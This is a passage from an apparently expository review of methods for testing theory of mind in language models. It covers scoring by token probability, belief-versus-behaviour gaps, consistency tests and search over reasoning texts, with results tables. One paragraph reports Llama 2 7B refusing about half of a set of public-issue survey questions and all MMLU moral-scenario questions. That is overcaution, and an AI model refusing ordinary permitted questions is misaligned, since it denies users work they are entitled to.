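GPT-4 improved most when the text stated that the character recognised the contents, while stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. The second and third rows therefore count against a popular explanation, suggested in the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), that models fail on the transparent bag because they have learned about such things only from text, without seeing them.

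The last two rows are controls for the sentence about recognising the contents, which raised GPT-4's accuracy by 69 points. An extra sentence puts more text between the label and the blank, which might by itself make the label less influential. However, a sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised accuracy by only 7 points. A sentence about visualising the contents, which also refers to a mental process, raised it by 35 points. So neither the added distance nor mentioning a mental process explains the whole improvement.

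Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching stories to familiar ones, because the helpful sentences made the stories no more like the standard test. That seems right, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because saying that someone recognises the ice cream comes close to saying what she believes and leaves the model little to infer. They acknowledge that going from looking to recognising is arguably part of theory of mind, so a model that needs help with this step lacks some of the ability. GPT-3.5's accuracy was only just above chance even with the most helpful sentence.

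Newer models can handle most of Ullman's alterations. De Haan and colleagues wrote fresh versions, in case the published ones had entered the training data, and had GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini write answers to them. The models mostly succeeded on the versions with an illegible label, a trustworthy friend, a self-written label and a phone call. They also solved the version with a transparent box and a misleading label. But they nearly always failed when a character returned after a flower had been moved to a different transparent container, or from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these two versions requires a mental picture of the room. The wording may also have contributed to the failures, since neither story mentions that the character looks around, and both end by stressing that he doesn't know what happened. In the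 summary of its reasoning on the suitcase story, Claude called it a classic false-belief task, which suggests that the familiar plot influenced its answer more than the fact that the flower was in plain view.

### Error or evidence?

A model that shifts towards "box" after "thinks" may be doing what a good reader does. The verb carries information that people also respond to, and a model that ignored it would miss part of the sentence's meaning. Models may also share some of their failures on the altered stories with people. Pi and colleagues cite a study by Strachan and colleagues in which human participants were relatively unsuccessful with transparent containers too.

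Using a clue is different from giving it the right weight, though. The passage says outright that Sean watched Anna move the book, and the choice of verb is only a hint. Converting the percentages for each group of passages into log-odds gives a rough comparison of how much each piece of information shifts the choice towards the Start location:

| | Shift when the character missed the move | Shift when the ending has "thinks" |
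|---|---|---|
| People | about 3.1 | about 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | about 3.0 | about 2.0 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | about 1.8 | about 3.1 |

The first figure for people assumes that they do equally well on true and false beliefs, and a person's single answer is not quite equivalent to a model's preference on a passage. Still, the differences are large. The 32-billion-parameter model responds to what the character saw about as strongly as people do, but gives the verb twice as much weight as they do. The 13-billion-parameter model gives more weight to the verb than to what happened in the story. By this measure, the larger model mainly gives too much weight to a real clue, and the verb generally overrides the facts of the story only in the smaller model.

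The second space in Ullman's popcorn story carries no information about Sam, so any effect it has is an error. Researchers could use such empty changes to measure how far a model's log-odds move when the information stays the same, and then check whether "thinks" moves them further. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that a shift after a single rewording was noise.

Researchers need to test more verbs to find out whether a model responds to the meaning of "thinks" or merely to a word that appears often in false-belief stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest "believes" and "assumes", which leave the truth equally open and should have a similar effect if meaning matters. "Knows" should have the opposite effect. In the version where Sean watches the move, "Sean knows the book is in the" should make "basket" more likely than "Sean thinks the book is in the" does. This test doesn't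 work in the false-belief version, because Sean doesn't know where the book is and neither location would make the sentence true.

*Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives examples of people using "know" for beliefs that turned out to be false, such as "I knew I was going to die out there". These uses mostly depend on the past tense or special context, so a present-tense test largely avoids them. It would also be useful to test "Sean looks for the book in the", which neither contains a verb of belief nor implies that the book is there. If its log-odds were close to those for "goes to get", the word "thinks" would account for most of the difference between the two original endings.

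## Does the likelier continuation match what the model says and predicts?

Suppose a model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket" after "Sean thinks the book is in the". It should then name the box when asked where Sean thinks the book is, and predict that he will walk over to the box. Given only that Sean went to the box for his book in a different story, it should infer that he believes the book is there. Most people would do all of this without noticing that these are separate tasks, but a language model can do one and fail at another.

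### The first token and the written answer

Many tests give a chat model a question with lettered options and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the likeliest letter was also the option that the model chose in writing. They gave six instruction-tuned models the academic test MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues. The models wrote the likeliest token at each step, and a trained classifier worked out which option each reply had chosen. These are the results for MMLU, in percent:

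| Model | Questions where the methods disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

On the survey questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. The two methods can disagree even when their accuracies are similar. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, but the methods pick different options on one question in ten.

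The mismatches arise because replies often open with a refusal or a phrase such as "Sure". These models always wrote their most likely token, so a reply that opened with a letter would have opened with the most likely letter. When a reply opens with something else, the researcher is comparing the probabilities of letters at a point where the model was not going to write one. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. Refusals did not account for all the mismatches, though, and a model has no reason to refuse a question about Sean's book, so opening phrases are the bigger concern for false-belief tests.

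Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample answer could make it worse. When the sample answer was "C", Llama 2 70B gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

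The probability that a reply names the box is a sum over every way the reply could open:

p(reply names the box) = Σ p(opening) × p("box" | opening)

First-token scoring measures each answer's probability only as the first token of the reply. In an invented example, a chat model begins its reply with "Sean thinks the book is in the" 95% of the time, then assigns a probability of 0.90 to "box" and 0.08 to "basket". As the first token of the reply, "box" has a probability of 0.001 and "basket" 0.002. First-token scoring therefore favours "basket" by two to one, although the model will name the box in at least 85% of its replies.

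The remedy is to supply the opening words of the answer and score the location that follows. The unfinished sentences in the 192 passages already supply those words, so the high mismatch rates don't apply to those experiments. Wang and colleagues tested only the first token and call for similar checks on methods that score complete answers.

When the two methods disagree, the written answer seems to be the better guide to a chat model's choice. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated MMLU questions with typos, swapped words or reordered options, and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones. For Mistral 7B, whose replies usually start with a letter, both figures were 0.52. Gemma 7B tended to start with "Answer:",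 and its accuracy was 30.2% for first-token answers and 50.8% for written ones. Reading the letter a token or two later, where it usually appeared, helped only slightly.

These are old models, but a more recent result suggests that the first token of a chat model's reply still has little to do with its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports results for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version gave its likeliest opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth likeliest about 0.0000003, yet it solved nearly as many mathematics problems when forced to begin with one of the unlikely tokens. In the base version, accuracy dropped from 70% with the likeliest opening token to 55% with the twentieth. So the tuned model's strong preference for one opening seems to be mostly stylistic.

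### What Mary knows and what Mary does

A model can also state a person's belief correctly, in writing, and then predict behaviour that doesn't fit it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test for this from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

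- Mental state: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all accepted in every respect. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These are some of the results, in percent correct, where guessing would give 50:

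| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 10% is too low to come from guessing. Llama 3.1 405B nearly always called the purchase unreasonable, as it would be if Mary knew about the mould. The wording of the question doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Gu and colleagues tried several versions on three of the models, and none scored above 30%.

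In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control instead of offering to help. When it was prompted to think step by step, its written reasoning went from the snake to the neighbour's safety and left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

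The near-perfect scores on mental-state questions may overstate the models' ability. In every story the main character is unaware of the problem, so a program that always answered "No" would score 100%. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, got 91.8% on these questions, well above the 62.1% of the 3-billion-parameter version and above OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. It is probably biased toward answering "No". As with Sean's story, a true-belief version, in which Mary has looked inside the can, would show whether a model's answers depend on what she knows.

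Reminding the models about awareness repaired most of the damage. The table gives percent correct for two models with different kinds of help:

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminded of its own answer about the character's awareness | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
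| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and specific instruction together | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

So these models could usually draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance when the prompt drew attention to it, but otherwise they often failed to take it into account. This is a serious limitation because in ordinary use nobody tells a model whose knowledge matters. Without such help, people did better than the models, and their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next, although this comparison used only 50 of the stories.

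### Is the gap in the probabilities too?

Gu and colleagues marked the models' answers as right or wrong, so their results show a gap in behaviour and not in likelihoods. A model might give "pay for the chips" a high probability as a continuation and still choose the other option when answering. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this by comparing the options' summed log probabilities, and found the gap there as well. Two of their three models also appear in the original study, which allows a rough comparison, in percent correct:

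| Model and question | Answers, Gu and colleagues | Log probabilities, Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mental state | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | 38.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judgement | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | 60.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | 41.7 | 69.4 |

For Llama, the gap between mental states and behaviour is about 50 points in its answers and 70 in its log probabilities. Qwen's overall accuracy is 28 points higher with log probabilities. The two studies also worded their prompts differently, so the scoring method may not explain all of these differences. Even so, the gap in answers and the gap in log probabilities are poor estimates of each other.

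Reminding Llama of its own answer about awareness raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it a solved behaviour question from a similar story raised the score slightly more, to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The solved example may have taught the model which kind of option to prefer, since the right prediction is always what an unaware person would do. If it had taught the model to use Mary's ignorance more generally, the model's judgements should have improved too.

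The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories with several characters, Saxena and colleagues found differences from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen did 7.3 points better on questions about how mental states change than on questions about what they are. Giving a model the characters' correct mental states does not always lead it to the right answer. With a table of them in the prompt, GPT-oss-20B got 14.5% of the DynToM questions right, about what guessing would give. Llama got 22.0% right and Qwen 42.2%.

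Saxena and colleagues leave open whether frontier models have the same gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that such models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but don't always act in line with what they say someone believes. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test for agents, several models did much better on direct questions about beliefs than on tasks that required using them. Some of that difference could come from other task demands, such as planning. The paper compares the gap to a theory that people have a fast, automatic system for tracking beliefs and a slower, deliberate one for reasoning about them. The comparison is imperfect because the models report beliefs more reliably than they use them, while in that theory people track beliefs with less effort than they reason about them.

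### From beliefs to actions and back

Theory of mind includes both predicting what Sean will do from what he believes and working out what he believes from what he does. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a single set of principles should support both, since that is what makes it a theory. A model whose principles differ from those humans use would still pass their test if it applied them consistently.

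The researchers built a world small enough to test every possibility. Jason stands in the corner of a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, which gives nine possible states of the world. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, which gives nine combinations of beliefs. He may like both fruits, only apples or only oranges, so there are 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations in total. The researchers described each one to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and read the probabilities of "box" and "basket" from its next-token distribution.

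The containers' actual contents should not affect the prediction, because Jason can act only on what he believes. The paper's model of human reasoning predicts that he will go to the basket only if he expects nothing he likes in the box and something he likes in the basket. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always predicting "box" would be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions agreed with this model more closely than with simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking, including a rule that always chose the box.

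The second world has the same logical structure. A man at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting takes the place of walking. If GPT-4o used the same principles in both worlds, its probabilities in one should closely predict those in the other. The researchers tested this for predicted actions and for three kinds of inference from an action:

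| What GPT-4o had to work out | Combinations in each world | Correlation between the worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| The desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The predictions for actions may agree more often than the correlation of 0.48 suggests. When one answer is right 85% of the time, a few disagreements lower a correlation sharply. If GPT-4o's predictions were all-or-nothing and favoured the distant option in 15% of cases in each world, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that predictions in the two worlds matched in 87% of cases, compared with about 75% if they were unrelated.

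The wording of the prompts may have lowered the correlation further. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), prints them in full. The fruit question asks which container the man "would" take fruit from, but the film question asks which screening he "should" go to. The film question can be read as a request for advice, and good advice would ignore his false beliefs, since the prompt also states which films are really showing. If the 2026 study kept that wording, its two worlds were not quite equivalent.

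The 0.78 correlation for beliefs, on the other hand, may overstate how well the model reasons about them. The prompts for belief inference state what the containers really hold, so a program that always assumed people's beliefs were true would give matching answers in both worlds without reasoning about minds. The 0.18 for desires is the strongest evidence against a shared set of principles, because the correlation is close to zero even though the question about desires has the same form in both worlds.

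### Turning predictions into inferences

Muchovej and colleagues also compared the two directions within each world. Bayes' rule shows what a reasoner's predictions imply about its inferences. For Jason's desires, it is:

p(desires | action, beliefs, contents) ∝ p(action | desires, beliefs, contents) × p(desires | beliefs, contents)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that his three possible tastes are equally likely beforehand. With invented predictions, the calculation looks like this:

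| Jason's tastes | Predicted probability of "basket" | Probability of these tastes after he chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes both fruits | 0.20 | 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.17 |
| Likes only apples | 0.10 | 0.10 / 1.20 = 0.08 |
| Likes only oranges | 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.20 = 0.75 |

A model with these predictions should give a probability of 0.25 that Jason likes apples (0.17 + 0.08) and 0.92 that he likes oranges. The researchers then asked GPT-4o directly about Jason's desires and read the probabilities of "likes" and "dislikes" for each fruit. If it gave a probability of 0.90 that Jason likes apples, its inference would be inconsistent with its own predictions.

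GPT-4o's direct inferences mostly did not match the calculated ones. In the earlier version, the two correlated at 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together in the film world, and did not correlate positively in the fruit world. The 2026 version also reports failure in both worlds.

In a second test, which doesn't depend on Bayes' rule, the researchers put the beliefs or desires that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction task and checked whether it predicted the action they were meant to explain. In the film world, it did so for 83.5% of desire inferences, 81.1% of belief inferences and 88.9% of joint inferences. The earlier version calls this agreement striking, but the 2026 version counts it as a failure because the test is lenient and a consistent reasoner should score close to 100%.

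That standard is too high for some of the questions. If Jason likes both fruits, no belief can explain why he would cross the room, since any belief he could have puts something he likes in the box beside him. This case makes up a sixth of the belief questions (one of three tastes and one of two actions), so even a reasoner who followed the paper's model of human reasoning could pass only 83% of them. GPT-4o's predictions differ somewhat from that model, so its maximum may be different, but 81% is not obviously a failure. Inferring beliefs at random would pass about half the time. The result therefore counts against the conclusion, in both versions, that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated.

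### How much does the GPT-4o study prove?

The researchers tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They predict that other language models will do similarly. Repeating the test on the newest closed models may be impossible because it needs token probabilities, which some providers no longer supply. Current open models would be the natural ones to test first.

GPT-4o also had to reply in JSON, a data format with a fixed place for each value, so the researchers knew where "box" or "basket" would appear and opening phrases could not interfere. But the format left GPT-4o no room to reason before it answered. It also wrote multiple values one after another, so the probabilities for oranges could depend on what it had just written about apples. With random sampling, that adds noise to the inferences. According to the earlier version, the method also overestimated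 the probability of two-token words such as "dislikes".

The Bayesian test also assumes that the probability of a word is the model's degree of belief in what the word describes. This is doubtful even in simple cases. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on texts that imply exact odds, such as 98 chances in 197 of "red" and 99 of "blue", and found that the models' probabilities did not reliably match those odds. Bayes' rule can magnify such errors. Suppose "basket" has a probability of 0.001 for one set of tastes and 0.004 for another. Once Jason goes to the basket, the second set becomes four times as likely as the first, although GPT-4o hardly ever expected him to go there in either case. The test that puts inferences back into the prediction task is less vulnerable to such errors, and GPT-4o did much better on it.

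People are not perfectly consistent either. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which people following another person's instructions often chose an object that the other person could not see. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules based on theories of human reasoning and did not test people on the two worlds. People might well treat a fifty-step walk differently from a 90-minute wait, and then their answers would not correlate perfectly across the two worlds either. Testing people on both worlds would show how much of GPT-4o's inconsistency is unusual.

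## What do next-token probabilities miss when a model reasons before answering?

If a researcher compares "box" and "basket" straight after Sean's story, the log-odds describe the answer the model would give at once. A reasoning model's answer depends on the steps it writes first, perhaps that Sean was in the kitchen when Anna moved the book, and on another run it may write different ones. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over every reasoning text r that the model could write:

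P(answer | story) = Σ P(r | story) × P(answer | story, r)

The probability that a model gives a particular answer after reasoning is a sum over every reasoning text r it could write, with P(answer | story, r) weighted by the probability of r. A reply's opening phrase leads to the same kind of sum, but reasoning can run to hundreds of words and change the model's answer. Scoring the location straight after the story gives P(answer | story, r) only for an empty r, which a reasoning model almost never writes. That score may be far from the probability that the model gives the answer after reasoning.

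### Estimating the sum

Nobody can list every possible reasoning text, but a researcher can sample them. The model writes N texts, using its ordinary probabilities, and the researcher takes the mean probability of "box" at the end of each:

P(box | story) ≈ [P(box | story, r₁) + … + P(box | story, r_N)] / N

The formula needs no weights, because likely texts turn up more often in the sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 of 20 texts conclude that Sean will look in the box and 6 that he will look in the basket. The probability of "box" as the next word is 0.99 after each of the 14 and 0.01 after each of the 6. The mean is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. A researcher who looked at only one text would report 0.99 or 0.01, and either number would make the model look almost certain. The probabilities are this extreme because a finished text has usually stated the location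 already, and the last word mostly repeats it. Most of the model's uncertainty is therefore about which text it will write.

For the same reason, averaging the probabilities is hardly more precise than counting the answers, so researchers lose little here when a provider withholds log probabilities. Researchers who do have them need to average the probabilities rather than the log-odds. In the example, the mean of the 20 log-odds is 1.84, while the log-odds of the mean probability are 0.83.

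Many studies instead set the sampling temperature to zero, as de Haan and colleagues did wherever a model allowed it, so that the software always picks the most likely next token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the model writes practically the same text each time, so repeating the test doesn't show the spread of answers it could give. Picking the most likely token at each step also doesn't necessarily produce the most likely text overall.

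### The likeliest word and the likeliest text

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that defines one distribution also defines the other. The two come apart when researchers sharpen them, which means raising every probability to a power α above 1 and rescaling, so that likely options gain at the expense of unlikely ones. Take a model that can start with token A or token B:

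| First token | Probability | Possible endings | Whole-text probabilities | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | two, equally likely | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.0162 |
| B | 0.4 | one, certain | 0.4 | 0.0256 |

A is the more likely first token, with probability 0.6 against 0.4 for B, but the most likely complete text starts with B. Sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, by raising each to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, gives B a 61% chance of coming first. Sharpening only the first-token probabilities in the same way gives A an 84% chance, because it ignores the text that follows.

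This makes whole-text sharpening attractive for reasoning, where a likely first step may not lead to any particular conclusion. But sharpening also treats different wordings of the same answer, such as "box" and "carton", as separate alternatives. If A's two endings both put Sean's belief in the box, the model will conclude "box" 60% of the time without sharpening, yet sharpening still favours B. The sharpened probabilities therefore don't show how often a model will name the box.

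### Searching for likely texts

Hu and Zhu (2026), in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, searched for texts with a high whole-text probability. Adding up every possible continuation is impossible, so they adapted an existing sampling method that only ever compares two texts:

1. The model writes some reasoning.
2. A program picks a random position, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
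3. The program keeps either the old text or the new one, with a preference for the likelier.
4. It repeats this while making the preference stronger.

The rule in step 3 accepts the new text with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new text from the old one. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) If the model proposes rewrites with its ordinary probabilities, the ratio simplifies to [p(new) / p(old)]^(α − 1). Hu and Zhu raised α from about 1.1 to 4, which corresponds to lowering the temperature from 0.90 to 0.25. At the start, the search would accept a text half as probable as the current one about 93% of the time, and at the end only 12.5% of the time. It therefore explores first and settles later. The name "simulated annealing" comes from the slow cooling of metals.

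Hu and Zhu tested three small models, Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B, on BigToM, a set of machine-written stories about beliefs and actions. The models could already predict actions from beliefs almost perfectly, so Hu and Zhu had them infer beliefs from actions instead, using 200 true-belief and 200 false-belief items. In one story, rain has opened a valve without Carlos noticing, and he asks a neighbour to open it. The model has to choose whether Carlos believes the valve is open or closed.

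When they answered directly, the models got 57.5% to 86% of the true-belief items right but only 40% to 46.5% of the false-belief items, which is worse than guessing. In Phi and Llama, step-by-step prompting and searching at a fixed temperature both tended to raise true-belief scores and lower false-belief scores. A stronger bias towards answering with the valve's real state would produce both changes, so they are not evidence of better reasoning about belief. In Qwen, these methods often improved false-belief accuracy without lowering true-belief accuracy. Hu and Zhu found that annealing did best on the two kinds of item combined, and its gains were largest on false beliefs.

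They also read what the models wrote. Under annealing, a model reasoned that Carlos would have no need to phone if he thought the valve was open. Under other methods, models sometimes reached right answers through bad reasoning. Llama wrote that the rain had opened the valve, then concluded that the valve must have been open before the rain. Qwen reached 64.5% on false beliefs with a fixed-temperature search, but in some of its texts, a change in the world automatically changed the character's belief.

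The fixed-temperature searches are a useful control because they also rewrite the text many times. Extra writing alone therefore probably does not explain why annealing outperforms them. The comparison with step-by-step prompting is less fair, since that method generated only one text, at temperature zero. A majority vote over many sampled texts, using the same amount of computation, would have been a stronger baseline.

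### Uncovering an ability or supplying one?

Hu and Zhu argue that the models already had the ability, because they neither retrained the models nor used an outside program to check answers. The lack of a checker supports this better than the lack of retraining. The search chooses between texts using only the model's own probabilities, so if it ends on the right answer more often, those probabilities must contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers directly. The paper's claim to recover the ability "directly from the base model" is too strong, though, because at least Phi and Llama were instruction-tuned.

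The model may not have worked out Carlos's belief before it started writing. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and every sentence it writes becomes input for the next one. Similarly, someone who needs paper to multiply large numbers can still multiply, but they don't know the answer when they start. Written steps are a legitimate part of what a model can do, but they add something that a single next-token distribution doesn't contain.

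Experiments that switch reasoning on and off suggest that what next-token probabilities miss varies by task. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) put 28 models in a text game in which people move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. At the end, someone has to name the contents of a container, and the model may tell a player something, ask a player something or pass. Telling and asking reduce the score, so the model should inform a teammate only if the teammate doesn't already know. When reasoning is off, the first token of the model's reply determines its choice.

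Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched ten human participants at judging what others knew, so they did not need written reasoning for that task. But no model did notably better than chance at recognising that it had itself left the room too early to know the answer. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both tasks. Without it, accuracy fell when the story contained more changes in what people knew, while extra irrelevant events made little consistent difference. This suggests a limit on how many such changes a model can follow before it writes anything.

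De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mainly makes existing skills more reliable. In one of their tests, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. The follow-up question may have hinted at a mistake, but Claude still had to find it. De Haan and colleagues suggest testing their view by giving a model without reasoning training several tries at each question and checking whether it ever succeeds. The questions would need to be open-ended, because with two options, random guessing finds the right answer within five tries 97% of the time.

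The content of the reasoning also matters, not just its length. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, fixed the first words of a model's reply and let it write the rest. These are results for Llama 3 8B on two multiple-choice tests of beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, in percent correct:

| Start of the reply | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|
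| No fixed opening | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| "Let's think step-by-step." | 64.0 | 54.6 |
| "Let's put ourselves in [name]'s shoes." | 67.5 | 59.2 |

Longer reasoning did not consistently go with higher accuracy. In the sum, a new opening shifts P(r | story) towards texts that consider the character's point of view. Reasoning can also lower accuracy, as when adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ToMATO from 77.7% to 50.5%.

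### How current models do

Frontier models no longer have trouble with the classic story. When de Haan and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 to answer in their own words, the models got every version right, including those about what one character thinks another believes. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results for a corrected version of BigToM, on which OpenAI's o1 scores about 99%. GPT-4o scores 98% without reasoning training, so the test can no longer show what reasoning adds.

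Part of this success depends on a familiar plot. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) found that GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on the classic story, but 75% and 87% respectively on randomly generated stories of the same length. Models can also exploit irrelevant patterns in the tests. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks this way, and that questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable to such shortcuts.

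Nested beliefs are a good example. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" sounds hard, but if all four watched the last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, checked an older test called Hi-ToM and found that only 2.5% of its four-level questions involved a separate event for each level. They wrote 1,000 questions that all do and asked for open-ended answers. These are the results in percent correct, without any instruction to reason step by step:

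| Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

When told to think step by step, GPT-6 Sol got 42% of the four-level questions right on the half of the stories written as narratives. People got 6.7% right at four levels, but they couldn't reread the stories, so their score is weak evidence of how well a careful reader could do. In the one-level column, which is closest to Sean's story, three of the four models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

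You and colleagues then had each model list who had seen or heard what, and used an ordinary computer program to answer the nested question from that list. GPT-6 Sol's score on five-level narrative questions rose from 44% with step-by-step prompting to 90%. Here the method supplies part of the ability, because the researchers wrote the program that does the last part of the reasoning. The improvement also suggests that the models record the events fairly well and go wrong mainly when they combine them.

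Models often fail on much simpler stories when nothing signals that a character's knowledge matters. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog stops out of his sight beside an injured person. Mark doesn't know about the person, so he will look for the dog, but many models predict that he will call for help. On 500 such questions with two options, GPT-5.4 scored 61% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, even though every model wrote out its reasoning first. Two people who each answered 50 of the questions scored 92%. Scores were similar when the questions were open-ended.

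More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which scored 57% at its low reasoning setting and 58% at its high one. Telling models to consider what the character knows added 14.8 points on average, much as reminders helped with the story of Mary and the mouldy chips. If few of the reasoning texts a model is likely to write address what Mark knows, longer texts won't change its answer much.

Results are better in some tests that require action. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models moved objects and sent characters in and out of rooms until someone held a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more across settings. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players with different professions had to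 pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, the sensible choice was the one word unrelated to both professions, and the model struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. The model had also written the scenarios, which may have helped it.

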